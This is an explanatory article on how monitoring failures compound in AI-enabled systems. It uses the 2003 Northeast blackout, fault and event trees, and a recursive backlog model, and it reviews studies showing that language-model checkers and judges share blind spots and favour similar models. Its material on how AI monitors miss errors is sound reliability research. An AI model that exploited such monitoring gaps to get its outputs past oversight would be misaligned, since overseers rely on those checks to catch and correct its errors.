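# How small monitoring failures compound into system-wide failure in AI-enabled systems

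## Partial failures and the checks meant to catch them

Organisations that run AI systems usually have several checks on them: software that tests inputs and outputs, people who review decisions, auditors who sample past work, and teams that respond when something breaks. Every check misses some failures. Most missed failures lead to a single bad decision, which somebody later corrects or which does little harm. Occasionally, a missed failure makes further failures more likely or leaves the remaining checks less able to catch them. A series of small failures can then bring down a system that would have survived any one of them. Engineers knew about this pattern long before they worked with AI systems.

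### The blackout of 14 August 2003

On the afternoon of August 14, 2003, an area of the northeastern and midwestern United States and Ontario with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand lost power. Some parts of the United States were without power for four days. AI played no part in the blackout, but the case is useful because the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed it almost minute by minute in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

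FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, ran its grid from a control room where software sounded an alarm whenever equipment changed state or passed a limit. Shortly after 14:14 that software stalled while processing an event. It had no alarm for its own failure, so the operators took the silence to mean that nothing was wrong. At 14:41 the server hosting the alarm program went down and a backup took over, as designed, but the stalled program was transferred too, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Both servers automatically paged the company's IT staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08, saw that every expected process was running, and considered the job done. The alarms were still not working, but the IT staff did not check with the control room.

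At 15:05 a high-voltage line touched an overgrown tree and shut down. Until then, the grid could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible losses, including that line. A second line hit a tree at 15:32 and a third at 15:41, and each loss pushed more current through the remaining lines. The neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, had called at 14:32 and again at 15:19 about a line that had briefly tripped. FirstEnergy's operator answered that there were no alarms in the control room and no sign of a problem. The regional coordinator, Midwest ISO, might have supplied an independent view, but one of its analysts had switched off the automatic trigger for its grid model while fixing something else, then forgot to switch it back on and went to lunch. A FirstEnergy operator did not tell the IT staff that "we've got something seriously sick" until 15:42.

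A fourth major line shut down at 16:05:57, and after that nobody could have stopped the outage from spreading. Within about seven minutes, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had gone offline. The investigators' modelling indicates that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed could have averted the blackout.

The dead alarm was only one cause of the blackout. Trees took out the first three lines, and the operators might still have failed to prevent the blackout with working alarms. FirstEnergy had never trained them on a simulated emergency, and nobody cut demand in the roughly twenty minutes between a shift supervisor's warning that they seemed to be losing the system and the loss of the fourth line. But the alarm failure kept the operators from acting earlier in the hour, when a smaller cut would have been enough. It also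 left them relying on out-of-date readings, which led them to dismiss callers who were right.

### Faults, failures and monitors

The standard vocabulary for such events comes from Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, who distinguish faults, errors and failures. A fault is the underlying defect, such as a programming mistake. An error is the wrong internal state that the defect produces once something sets it off. A failure occurs when the service itself departs from what it should deliver. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, drew these as a chain that continues past its own end: a fault, once activated, produces an error, the error propagates into a failure, and the failure causes a new fault somewhere else. (In discussions of AI decisions, "error" usually just means a wrong answer, and that plainer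 sense applies below.)

A partial failure is a fault that impairs part of a system while the whole keeps running. FirstEnergy's alarms had stopped working, but the rest of the computer system went on collecting valid measurements and sending them to neighbouring utilities. A silent failure raises no error or alarm because the output still looks normal. The control room's chart recorders failed this way. Once the servers were down, the paper kept scrolling while the pens repeated the last valid reading as a flat line, and the investigators found no sign that any operator noticed.

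A monitor is any check, automated or human, meant to detect failures in a running system. Its detection rate is the share of failures it catches, and its detection delay is the time from the start of a failure until somebody recognises it. The delay for the Ohio alarm software was about 88 minutes. A monitor's false-alarm rate is how often it raises an alert when nothing is wrong.

A monitor that catches more failures usually raises more false alarms too. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor at Microsoft that opens an incident when more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour. Engineers could lower the threshold or shorten the window to catch more problems sooner, but they would also get more false alarms, each of which takes time away from a real incident. False alarms can also do direct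 damage. The fourth Ohio line shut down because its protective relay, which cuts off a line when it detects a short circuit, responded to a heavy overload as if it were one.

A monitoring gap exists when no working monitor covers a type of failure, a place or a period, or when an alert leads to no action. Most of these gaps occurred at once in Ohio. The control room had no alarms for an hour and a half, the first line to fail was not one that Midwest ISO monitored as critical, and the IT staff responded to pages with a restart that left the alarms frozen.

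### Why AI components tend to fail silently

Much ordinary software fails in ways that other software can detect. A program crashes, a request times out, or a database rejects a malformed entry. But a language model that misreads a document still returns a fluent paragraph, and a classifier that picks the wrong category still returns a valid one. The wrong answer has the same form as a right one, so a check on form passes both. Somebody has to know the right answer or work it out again to tell them apart, which is often the work the AI system was meant to save.

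Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguish operational monitoring, which checks whether the service stays up, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended. An AI component can stay up while continually giving bad answers. To monitor functionality, engineers need "ground truth", a set of known correct answers to compare against, but the literature reviewed in the report describes such answers as often late, expensive or unavailable once a system is in use. Many models also give different outputs for the same input, so a changed answer is not by itself evidence of a fault.

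Chen and colleagues studied incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024. In a subset of serious incidents that they examined in detail, 14.5% were cases of "invalid inference", in which the model ran and the service returned a bad result without reporting an error. Some of the causes were outside the model. Worn-out graphics processors could turn answers into gibberish. In another case, code meant to handle a failed deployment suppressed the error message, and an invalid model kept serving requests.

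In the study's wider set of incidents, people rather than monitors caught 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. This is consistent with the idea that automated checks miss AI failures, but doesn't prove it. Nearly half of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from tools built for other kinds of service. The monitoring was also less varied, with about 26 distinct monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents, compared with 74 for the other services. Some of the difference in detection is therefore probably due to the services being new, and it may have narrowed since early 2024. Better tools would still face the basic difficulty of telling a plausible wrong answer from a plausible right one.

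### The layers around a system

Take an invented example: an insurer whose AI system decides 10,000 claims a day. The company might place five kinds of check around it.

Input checks run before the model and can reject an insurance claim that has no policy number or gives an accident date in the future. They will pass a complete, well-formed claim of a kind the model has never handled, unless engineers have also added a check that compares new claims with past ones. They also don't evaluate the model's decision.

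Output checks examine a model's decision. A simple rule can block a payment above the policy limit, and a second model can assess the case from scratch. Both use the same file as the first model, so if a scanned invoice shows the wrong amount, either check may well pass a wrong decision. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, a chapter on the reliability of AI agents, propose checkpoints that hold back a model's output and call in a person when the model is too uncertain. These checkpoints miss mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

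Human reviewers can do what neither of these can, such as telephone the claimant or remember a fraud from last year. Their limit is volume. Rao and colleagues report the worry that people cannot keep pace with the speed and complexity of what they are supposed to oversee, and 10,000 claims a day is a lot of reading. (The people who caught so many of Microsoft's incidents were mostly not reviewers in this sense at all. They were engineers and customers who ran into the problem.)

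In periodic audits, auditors review a sample of closed claims, with more time per case and sometimes with knowledge of how the case turned out. They can find patterns that no single claim reveals, such as the system underpaying one type of injury. But if an error begins the day after an audit, auditors can't find it until the next one.

Incident response starts only after an alert. Chen and colleagues divide the work into detection, triage (finding the right team), diagnosis and mitigation, and a weak start slows the later stages. Microsoft's engineers took longer to fix incidents reported by people than those detected by monitors, partly because a monitor's ticket names the failing service and often links to a repair guide. Generative-AI incidents took an average of 1.12 units of time to mitigate, compared with 0.65 for incidents elsewhere, in the normalised figures that Microsoft disclosed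 in place of actual times. Some organisations may have no agreed next step after an alert. One participant in the workshops behind the NIST report said it was unclear what the plan is once a monitor has found an anomaly.

Two problems affect all five layers. The first is that the checks themselves can fail. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) divides an AI system into eleven layers, from hardware to autonomous agents, and includes monitoring as one of them. The typical failures it lists for monitoring are silent failure, undetected drift (gradual change in steps too small to notice individually) and alert fatigue, where people stop attending to alarms because there are too many. The second problem is that each check covers only part of the system. Xing and Lin point out that monitoring each layer separately can hide an anomaly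 that spans several, such as when a slow change in the incoming data lowers a model's confidence, which then shifts its decisions. Both chapters argue from engineering experience and illustrative cases, and neither measures how often these problems occur.

### The example in numbers

Suppose the insurer's system gets 200 of its 10,000 daily decisions wrong. An automated checker catches 80% of these errors, leaving 40. A human reviewer then catches 75% of the rest, leaving 10. Together the two checks stop 95% of the errors, and one decision in a thousand is still wrong when it goes out.

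| Stage | Share of errors caught | Errors remaining per day |
|---|---|---|
| AI system's decisions | – | 200 |
| Automated checker | 80% | 40 |
| Human reviewer | 75% | 10 |

The calculation assumes the reviewer is as likely to catch an error the checker missed as any other error, which is doubtful if the same claims fool both.

It also leaves out false alarms. If the checker flagged 5% of the 9,800 correct decisions, it would raise 490 false alerts a day alongside its 160 true ones, so about three in four alerts would be false. When real errors are rare, a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can therefore still produce mostly false alerts. Chen and colleagues measured the share of alerts that were false, rather than the false-alarm rate, and found that it was 11.0% for generative-AI incidents reported by monitors and 3.8% for those in other services.

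### What the ten missed errors can do

In the mildest case, each of the ten errors affects only its own claim. A claimant receives too little and perhaps appeals, but the next day's claims are unaffected. The insurer loses something on ten cases a day and can decide whether a better checker is worth the money.

Undetected errors can also accumulate in the company's records. The system still makes 200 errors a day and the two checks still catch 190, so the total grows steadily by ten a day, reaching 900 over a 90-day gap between audits. An audit that finds the pattern can in principle clear the backlog.

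A missed error can also damage later detection. If the insurer tunes the checker on its closed claims, those claims include missed errors labelled as correct, and the checker gradually learns to accept claims like them. If its detection rate slips from 80% to 70%, 60 errors reach the reviewer and 15 get past instead of 10, although the AI system itself is no worse. Those 15 then join the examples for the next round of tuning. Monitoring failures compound in a sequence like this, called a recursive cascade, in which missed failures raise the rate of new failures or lower the chance of catching them.

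Such a sequence is not inevitable. Someone may discover the problem by auditing the examples before the next tuning, or through a run of customer complaints. Many faults do not last long enough to start one. Among the serious generative-AI incidents that Chen and colleagues examined, 19.7% cleared up through automatic retries and similar safeguards, without repair by engineers.

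## Models that treat an accident as a chain of separate events

Most formal safety analysis uses discrete-event models, which are simpler than a recursive cascade. They describe an accident as separate events, each with a probability, passing through fixed barriers. The insurer's arithmetic, in which 200 daily errors shrink to 40 and then to 10, is a small example.

### Dominoes, trees and slices of cheese

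In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, pictured an industrial injury as the last of five falling dominoes. A worker's background leads to a personal failing such as recklessness, which leads to an unsafe act or a neglected hazard, which causes an accident, which causes the injury. Removing any domino keeps the later ones from falling, and Heinrich advised removing the unsafe act or hazard. His emphasis on workers' failings is now out of favor, but the idea of preventing an accident by removing one link in the chain is still in use.

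Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised fault trees in the early 1960s for a missile launch system. The analyst writes an unwanted outcome at the top, works backwards to its possible causes, and joins them with gates. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all of its inputs occur, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities if they are independent. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one input occurs, so its probability is one minus the probability that none of them does.

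At the insurer, a wrong decision goes out only if the AI system errs AND the checker misses it AND the reviewer misses it. "The checker misses it" might have an OR gate under it, because the checker could be offline, or running but judge wrongly. If it were offline 1% of the time and missed 20% of errors the rest of the time, its overall miss rate would be 1 − 0.99 × 0.80, or 20.8%. Once the tree is complete, the analyst lists the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the outcome. A failure that is enough by itself is called a single point of failure.

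An event tree runs forwards. It starts from an initiating event, such as a wrong decision by the AI system, and splits at each barrier into a branch where the barrier works and one where it doesn't. The probability of any outcome is the product of the probabilities along its path. When the barriers are independent, the path on which everything fails has the probability

P(harm) = P(initiating event) × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

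where each m is the miss rate of one barrier, meaning one minus its detection rate. For the insurer this is 2% × 20% × 25%, or 0.1%, which is the one decision in a thousand that goes out wrong.

The psychologist James Reason developed the best-known model of such barriers from 1990 onwards. Each barrier is a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes are its weaknesses, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. The holes open, close and move. Some come from active failures, the slips and violations of people working directly with the system. Others come from latent conditions, which designers and managers create long beforehand. For example, a hospital pharmacy might store two similarly packaged drugs side by side for years before somebody picks up the wrong one.

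*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), an article on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes the Swiss cheese model as an older conception that assumes failure is random. This fits the way many people use the diagram, but it seems unfair to Reason, whose account allows earlier failures to lead to later ones. Understaffing, for example, is a latent condition that can open holes in several slices at once. However, his account gives no way to calculate how much one hole widens another.

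### What the models are good for

Discrete-event models are useful because people can calculate with them. Halving any one of the AI system's error rate, the checker's miss rate or the reviewer's miss rate would cut the insurer's daily total from ten wrong decisions to five, so the company can choose whichever is cheapest. People can also check the result. If the insurer expects ten wrong decisions a day and an audit finds thirty, some number in the model must be wrong.

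The models also expose single points of failure that a designer might overlook. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, analysed a system in which three language models each read a chemical's page from the European Chemicals Agency and list its official hazard statements. A voting program then keeps every statement that a majority of the models report. If the voter fails with probability v, then

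P(system fails) = v + (1 − v) × P(at least two models fail)

The system fails at least as often as its voter, no matter how many models the designers add. In this case, a voter that failed on 5% of requests would have removed most of the trio's advantage over its second-best member.

### When two checks miss the same errors

The formula for harm is reliable only if the checker and the reviewer miss errors independently. Suppose the insurer tests its reviewer on all 200 of a day's errors, without revealing the checker's results. The reviewer misses 50, or 25% as before, but 30 of those 50 are among the 40 errors that the checker missed.

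| | Reviewer catches | Reviewer misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker catches | 140 | 20 | 160 |
| Checker misses | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Now 30 errors a day get past both checks instead of 10, although neither check performs any worse on its own test. The reviewer misses 12.5% of the errors that the checker catches and 75% of those that it doesn't. Only the 75% affects how many errors get past both checks. An event tree that used this figure would give the right answer, since multiplying along a path is always valid when each miss rate is conditional on the earlier misses. The mistake is to use the reviewer's overall miss rate of 25%.

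Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the overlap. If two checks have miss rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the independent case, and the second is the extra overlap, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58 in the table. With miss rates of 20% and 25%, the number of errors passing both checks could be anything from 0 to 40 a day, depending on the correlation. Separate tests of the checker and the reviewer cannot narrow that range, so the insurer has to record both verdicts on the same claims.

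The overlap often has an identifiable source. In a common-cause failure, several checks fail at once for one shared reason. The Ohio utility's main and backup servers failed this way because both ran the same stalled alarm program. At the insurer, the shared reason could be an invoice with the wrong amount. Only an analyst who thinks of such an invoice can add it to the fault tree as an event that makes both checks fail.

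For causes that nobody can list one by one, engineers use the beta-factor correction. They assume that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a shared cause that disables all the components, and that the rest occur independently. For two identical components that each fail with probability Q,

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

If two copies of a component each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 occasions. If 10% of failures have a shared cause (β = 10%), both fail together about once in 930. Even a small share of such failures therefore makes a second copy much less protective than multiplying the two failure rates suggests.

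Tunctürk and colleagues adapt the method to components of unequal quality by defining the shared part as a fraction of the best component's failures. At the insurer, a shared fraction of 10% would let about 12 errors through each day. For 30 errors a day to get through, about 71% of the checker's misses would have to come from causes that also make the reviewer miss the error.

### Do AI monitors share blind spots?

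Companies increasingly use one language model to check another, so it matters how much their mistakes overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong options would have produced 33%. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture were more likely to pick the same wrong answer, and so were more accurate models, even when they shared neither company nor architecture.

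Some of this agreement presumably arises because certain questions have one especially plausible wrong answer. Whatever the reason, a monitor that gives the same wrong answer will still approve it. When Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers instead of the official ones, the grades overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because shared mistakes counted as correct.

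*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found a similar leniency in models that judge written answers. Its measure of similarity subtracts the agreement expected by chance, given each model's accuracy. Without an answer key, nine models marked other models' answers to 8,707 exam-style questions. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51%, against 41% for the smaller Qwen model).

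Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They note that this is a correlation, and they didn't establish its cause. If the trend has continued, more capable checkers miss fewer errors, but a larger share of the errors they miss will get past the other checkers too.

Adding more judges seems to help less than one would hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effectively independent votes:

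effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With k = 9 judges, the result is 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Even on the items where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes, so the ambiguity of many other items does not fully explain why the judges made the same errors. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would be worth between four and six votes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. The errors of three leading models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

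#### Does it help to mix models?

A second checker from a different developer may accept nearly as many of the same false claims as one from the same developer. Gorbett and colleagues paired 15 models from five families to judge the same true and false claims. They read each model's verdict from its text output and from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing across families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. About half of the overlap came from the models' individual error rates, which mixing families does not reduce. An insurer choosing a second checker should probably give more weight to its accuracy than to who developed it.

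For text outputs, the average correlation was about 0.25. If the insurer replaced its human reviewer with a second model that had the same 25% miss rate, and the two models' misses were correlated to this degree, about 19 errors a day would get through. That is still nearly twice as many as if the misses were independent.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured a much stronger overlap in failures among AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. In the main experiment, one agent handed its work to another over 18,000 automatically scored tasks. When both agents ran on the same model, they failed 39.4% and 37.2% of the time. If these failures were independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. Switching the second agent to a different model reduced the association significantly. But with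 models from different vendors, both agents still failed on about 33% of tasks, compared with the 14% expected if their failures were independent.

Handoffs inflate these numbers because when the first agent produces a bad result, the second has to work from it. Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments where the agents worked separately, so handoffs can't be the whole explanation. The agents that handed off work were doing the task together, not monitoring one another, and a dedicated checker's failures might overlap less with those of the agent it checks.

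The hazard-statement study had more encouraging results. Its two weaker models never failed in the same run, although about three such runs would be expected if their failures were independent. The vote corrected 36 of the 37 failures by a single model. Its one mistake came when a call to one model failed outright, leaving the other two to agree with each other. But the study covered only nine chemicals, and Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that chance alone would produce no joint failures more than half the time.

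How often models all fail together also depends on the form of the task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, reports almost no multiple-choice questions that every model got wrong. Every model did get some mathematics, programming and science questions with free-form answers wrong, and estimates based on pairwise correlation understated how often this happened by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. A company with five checkers therefore can't safely infer how often all five fail together from how often pairs of them do.

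The studies are strong evidence against assuming that AI checks are independent, but they don't provide a correlation that an engineer could look up and use. The figures vary widely with the task, and many of the models are now at least a generation old. The studies also provide little evidence about a model paired with a human reviewer, the arrangement at the insurer.

Measuring the overlap in a running system is difficult because it requires knowing which decisions were wrong. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this problem by pairing each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and looking for pairs where both models accept both claims. In each such pair, both models have accepted the same false claim, so the method finds shared errors without an answer key. On three of their datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their text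 outputs were false, and the method could prove that at least 2% to 11% were false. It cannot detect cases where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

### Objections from Perrow and Leveson

Some safety researchers think that correcting the probabilities doesn't solve the main problem. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, that certain systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't readily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that there is so little slack between steps that a disturbance spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. Analysts can assign a probability to each failure they list, but Perrow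 thought their lists leave out the dangerous combinations of failures.

Perrow was also suspicious of redundancy, because extra safety devices add complexity. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) recount in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island gave conflicting readings, which left the operators more confused. Kroll and colleagues take up Perrow's complaint that organisations multiply a series of small probabilities, get a tiny number and stop worrying, even though some of the inputs are manufacturers' own claims that assume perfect maintenance.

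The engineer Nancy Leveson objects to the chain-of-events model itself. An accident can happen even when every component meets its specification. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model that presents it as current, and a technician who follows it. None of the three has obviously failed, yet the repair is wrong. A fault tree built only from component failures would not include this accident.

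Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. Operators, software, managers and regulators are all controllers. Each gives instructions to the level below, receives feedback from it, and relies on an internal picture of its state. An accident occurs when these controls fail to keep the system within safe limits, often because a controller's picture has become wrong. The analyst looks for instructions that a controller could omit, give wrongly, give at the wrong time or stop too soon, and then for the missing feedback that would let this happen.

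The Ohio blackout fits this description because the operators and the IT staff both acted on incorrect beliefs about the system. An event tree would treat the neighbouring utility's phone calls as a separate barrier from the alarms. But the operators dismissed the calls because their alarms were silent, so the two barriers were not independent.

### When a corrected event model is enough

These objections are strongest for systems like power grids and reactors. The insurer's claims process is neither tightly coupled nor especially complex. A claim can wait a day, a customer can appeal, and one wrong payment doesn't usually trigger another. A new theory of accidents wouldn't improve on the event tree's estimate here. If the reviewer misses 75% of the errors that reach the review stage, the tree gives 2% × 20% × 75%, or 0.3%, which exactly matches the 30 wrong decisions a day.

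An analyst using STAMP can find that nobody sends appeal results back to the team running the checker, but the method doesn't produce a probability, which a manager needs to choose between a better checker and a second reviewer. The case for the structural view also relies heavily on studies of famous disasters, which leave out the complex, tightly coupled systems that never had a disaster.

High reliability theory grew out of that last point. Its proponents studied organisations that ran hazardous operations for long periods without a major accident, and attributed their safety to constant training, redundancy, a strong safety culture and giving front-line staff the authority to act. Williams and Yampolskiy describe how Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile this theory with Perrow's. An accident may be certain eventually, but "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" if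 the expected wait for one is much longer than the life of the system. A system with a one in 10,000 chance of disaster each year has about a 0.3% chance over thirty years. This argument answers the claim of inevitability, but it depends on the annual chance being correct and stable.

Pan and colleagues conclude that established reliability methods still work for AI systems once engineers redefine terms such as failure, repair and exposure. They add that engineers should not multiply component reliabilities without evidence that the components fail independently.

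A correction based only on how pairs of components behave can still misstate the reliability of the whole group. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed two patterns of failure for three components that each worked 60% of the time. Each pair succeeded together equally often in both patterns, yet all three worked together 39.2% of the time in one and 33.0% in the other. The researchers then fitted a standard statistical model to simulated data from the worse pattern and calculated a minimum reliability that should have held in 95% of trials. It held in 36% of trials with 250 tasks each and in 1% with 2,000, because more data only narrowed the estimate around the wrong value. They propose measuring how often larger groups succeed together and claiming no more than those measurements support. For four agents that all succeeded together on 53% of tasks, pairwise data could guarantee only 25%, and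 adding data on groups of three raised this to 41%.

Even a carefully corrected model predicts that the insurer will miss 30 wrong decisions on the first day and 30 on the hundredth. Conditional miss rates, beta factors and correlations describe how the checks fail together, but the model treats them all as constants, so an error missed today doesn't change the chance of catching one tomorrow. This is reasonable if each error affects only its own claim, but not if the insurer tunes its checker on closed claims that contain errors the checker missed.

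## A recursive model in which missed failures weaken later detection

A single equation can model how errors missed today affect how many are missed tomorrow. The values used here are illustrative and are not estimates for any real system.

Let U be the number of undetected faults in a system at the start of a period, say a week. A fault here is anything wrong that stays in place until somebody removes it, such as a mislabelled tuning example, a false entry in a customer's record, or a check that an engineer switched off and forgot. During the week λ new faults arrive from outside, and each undetected fault causes b further ones. The checks then find and remove a share d of everything present. The number left for the following week is

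next U = (1 − d) × ((1 + b) × U + λ)

Suppose λ is 10, b and d are both 0.5, and the week begins with 20 undetected faults. Those 20 cause 10 more and another 10 arrive, which makes 40. The checks remove half, so the next week begins with 20 again.

More generally, each undetected fault becomes 1 + b faults, and a share 1 − d of those survive the checks. The backlog settles only if (1 − d) × (1 + b) is less than one, which is the same as requiring

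d > b / (1 + b)

With b at 0.5, the threshold is one third, regardless of the number of new faults. Ten times as many new faults would make the settled backlog ten times larger but would not make a stable system unstable.

| Detection rate d | New faults missed at their first check | Backlog settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 20 |
| 0.40 | 6.0 | 60 |
| 0.35 | 6.5 | 260 |
| 0.30 | 7.0 | no level; it keeps growing |

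An event tree that followed only new faults would produce the middle column, where the worst system looks 40% worse than the best. The right-hand column depends on the later effects of missed faults. Early measurements would not clearly distinguish the systems in the last two rows. Starting from no backlog, the system with a detection rate of 0.35 has 31 undetected faults after five weeks, and the one with a rate of 0.30 has 39. After fifty weeks, the first has 187 and the second has 1,465.

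The equation assumes that each week the checks are as likely to catch an old fault as a new one. This is too optimistic, because faults that have survived one check are probably harder to find. At the insurer, the reviewer missed 75% of the errors that the checker had already missed. The equation also allows the backlog to grow forever, which is too pessimistic, since a real system eventually runs out of records to corrupt or fails so obviously that somebody turns it off.

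### When the backlog weakens the checks

So far the detection rate has stayed fixed. Now let it fall as undetected faults pile up:

d = 0.5 − c × U

With c at 0.001, every 100 undetected faults lower the checks' detection rate by ten percentage points. There are now two levels at which the backlog stays constant from week to week, one near 25 and one near 135. From anywhere below 135, the backlog moves towards 25 and stays there. The upper level is a tipping point. Above it, the checks remove fewer faults than the week has added, and the larger backlog weakens the checks further, so the following week is worse.

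Suppose a faulty data import adds 100 faults at once. If the backlog was 25, it jumps to 125 and the system recovers. If earlier trouble had left the backlog at 40, the same import raises it to 140 and the system never recovers on its own. The two cases look similar at first, with backlogs of 115 and 146 after five weeks. After twenty weeks the backlogs are 55 and 436, and the second system's checks catch only 6% of faults.

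At the tipping point, the checks still catch about 36% of faults, which is above the one-third threshold calculated by assuming a fixed detection rate. A manager relying on that threshold would think the system was safe even at this point.

The margin can also shrink without any shock. If c rises from 0.001 to 0.0015, the stable level rises only from 25 to 30, while the tipping point drops from 135 to 75. At a c of about 0.0018, the two levels meet at roughly 43 and disappear, and above that value any backlog grows. Missed failures can't be counted by definition, but even if they could, the size of the backlog would give little warning.

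The analysis so far assumes that undetected faults make detection worse, but they might improve it. A large backlog often causes problems that customers notice, and their complaints bring in people who look harder for faults. In that case c is negative and the backlog limits itself. We can't determine from the equation which effect is stronger in a particular system; that requires evidence from the system itself.

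### What changes compared with a chain of events

Unlike an event tree, the recursive model lets the probabilities change, so using it requires knowing what state the system was in beforehand. The same faulty import is harmless at a backlog of 25 and disastrous at 40.

This makes it hard to name a single root cause. Without the import, the second system would not have collapsed that week, but at a backlog of 40, any other source of about 95 faults would also have caused a collapse. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen made this point about industrial accidents in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He argued that if a safety measure had prevented the supposed root cause, another cause would very likely have triggered the accident at another time.

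Removing the trigger may also fail to restore the system. For example, the number of new faults might triple from 10 to 30 a week while the backlog is at its stable level of 25. If the surge lasts thirteen weeks, the backlog reaches 131 and then drains away. If it lasts fourteen weeks, the backlog reaches 143 and keeps growing, even though new faults are back to 10 a week. An event tree with constant probabilities would predict a return to normal in both cases. Somebody has to clear part of the backlog or strengthen the checks for the second system to recover. Removing ten faults would be enough in the fourteenth week, but the number needed grows every week after that.

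The recursive model and the event tree give the same answer for many systems. When missed errors cause no further ones and do not affect the checks, b and c are both zero, and the recursive model adds only a count of old errors. The two also agree near the stable level. An engineer who tested the checks at a backlog of 25 would find a steady detection rate of about 48%, and an event tree built on that figure would be right every week. It would fail only after a large shock or a change in c, so a long record of correct predictions is little evidence of how it would perform then.

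### Blackouts as branching processes

Power engineers have tested the threshold idea on real failures, using a branching process. In this model, each failure (a "parent") independently causes a random number of further failures ("children"), which can then cause their own. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (Qi, Ju and Sun, 2014) explains that a cascade always dies out if parents average one child or fewer, but may continue indefinitely if they average more than one. The equation above has the same threshold if a fault's children are all the further undetected faults it directly causes before the checks remove it. With b at 0.5, the average is 0.5 when the checks catch half the faults, and it reaches one when they catch a third.

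Near the threshold, cascade sizes vary widely. According to *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (2020), when the average is at most one, there are many small cascades and progressively fewer large ones, up to a cutoff. When the average is above one, cascades fall into two groups, small ones that die out and very large ones.

The most useful measurements come from *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events* (Dobson and Carreras, 2010), which analyzes ten years of records from a North American utility. It groups 8,864 line outages into 5,227 cascades, starting a new cascade after any gap of more than an hour and a new stage after any gap of more than a minute. The 6,254 outages in the first stages led to 1,143 in the second, or 0.18 per outage. This ratio rose to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68 in later stages and levelled off at around 0.75, an increase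 hidden by the overall average of 0.29. Most cascades therefore end after the first stage, but those that continue become less likely to end.

The rise may occur because each outage weakens the grid for the next, or because cascades that reach a fifth stage happen on days when the grid was already in trouble. Dobson and Carreras also sorted the outages by time and ignored their causes, so a common-cause failure can look like a cascade in their data. If one storm brought down two lines ten minutes apart, the lines count as parent and child even if neither affected the other.

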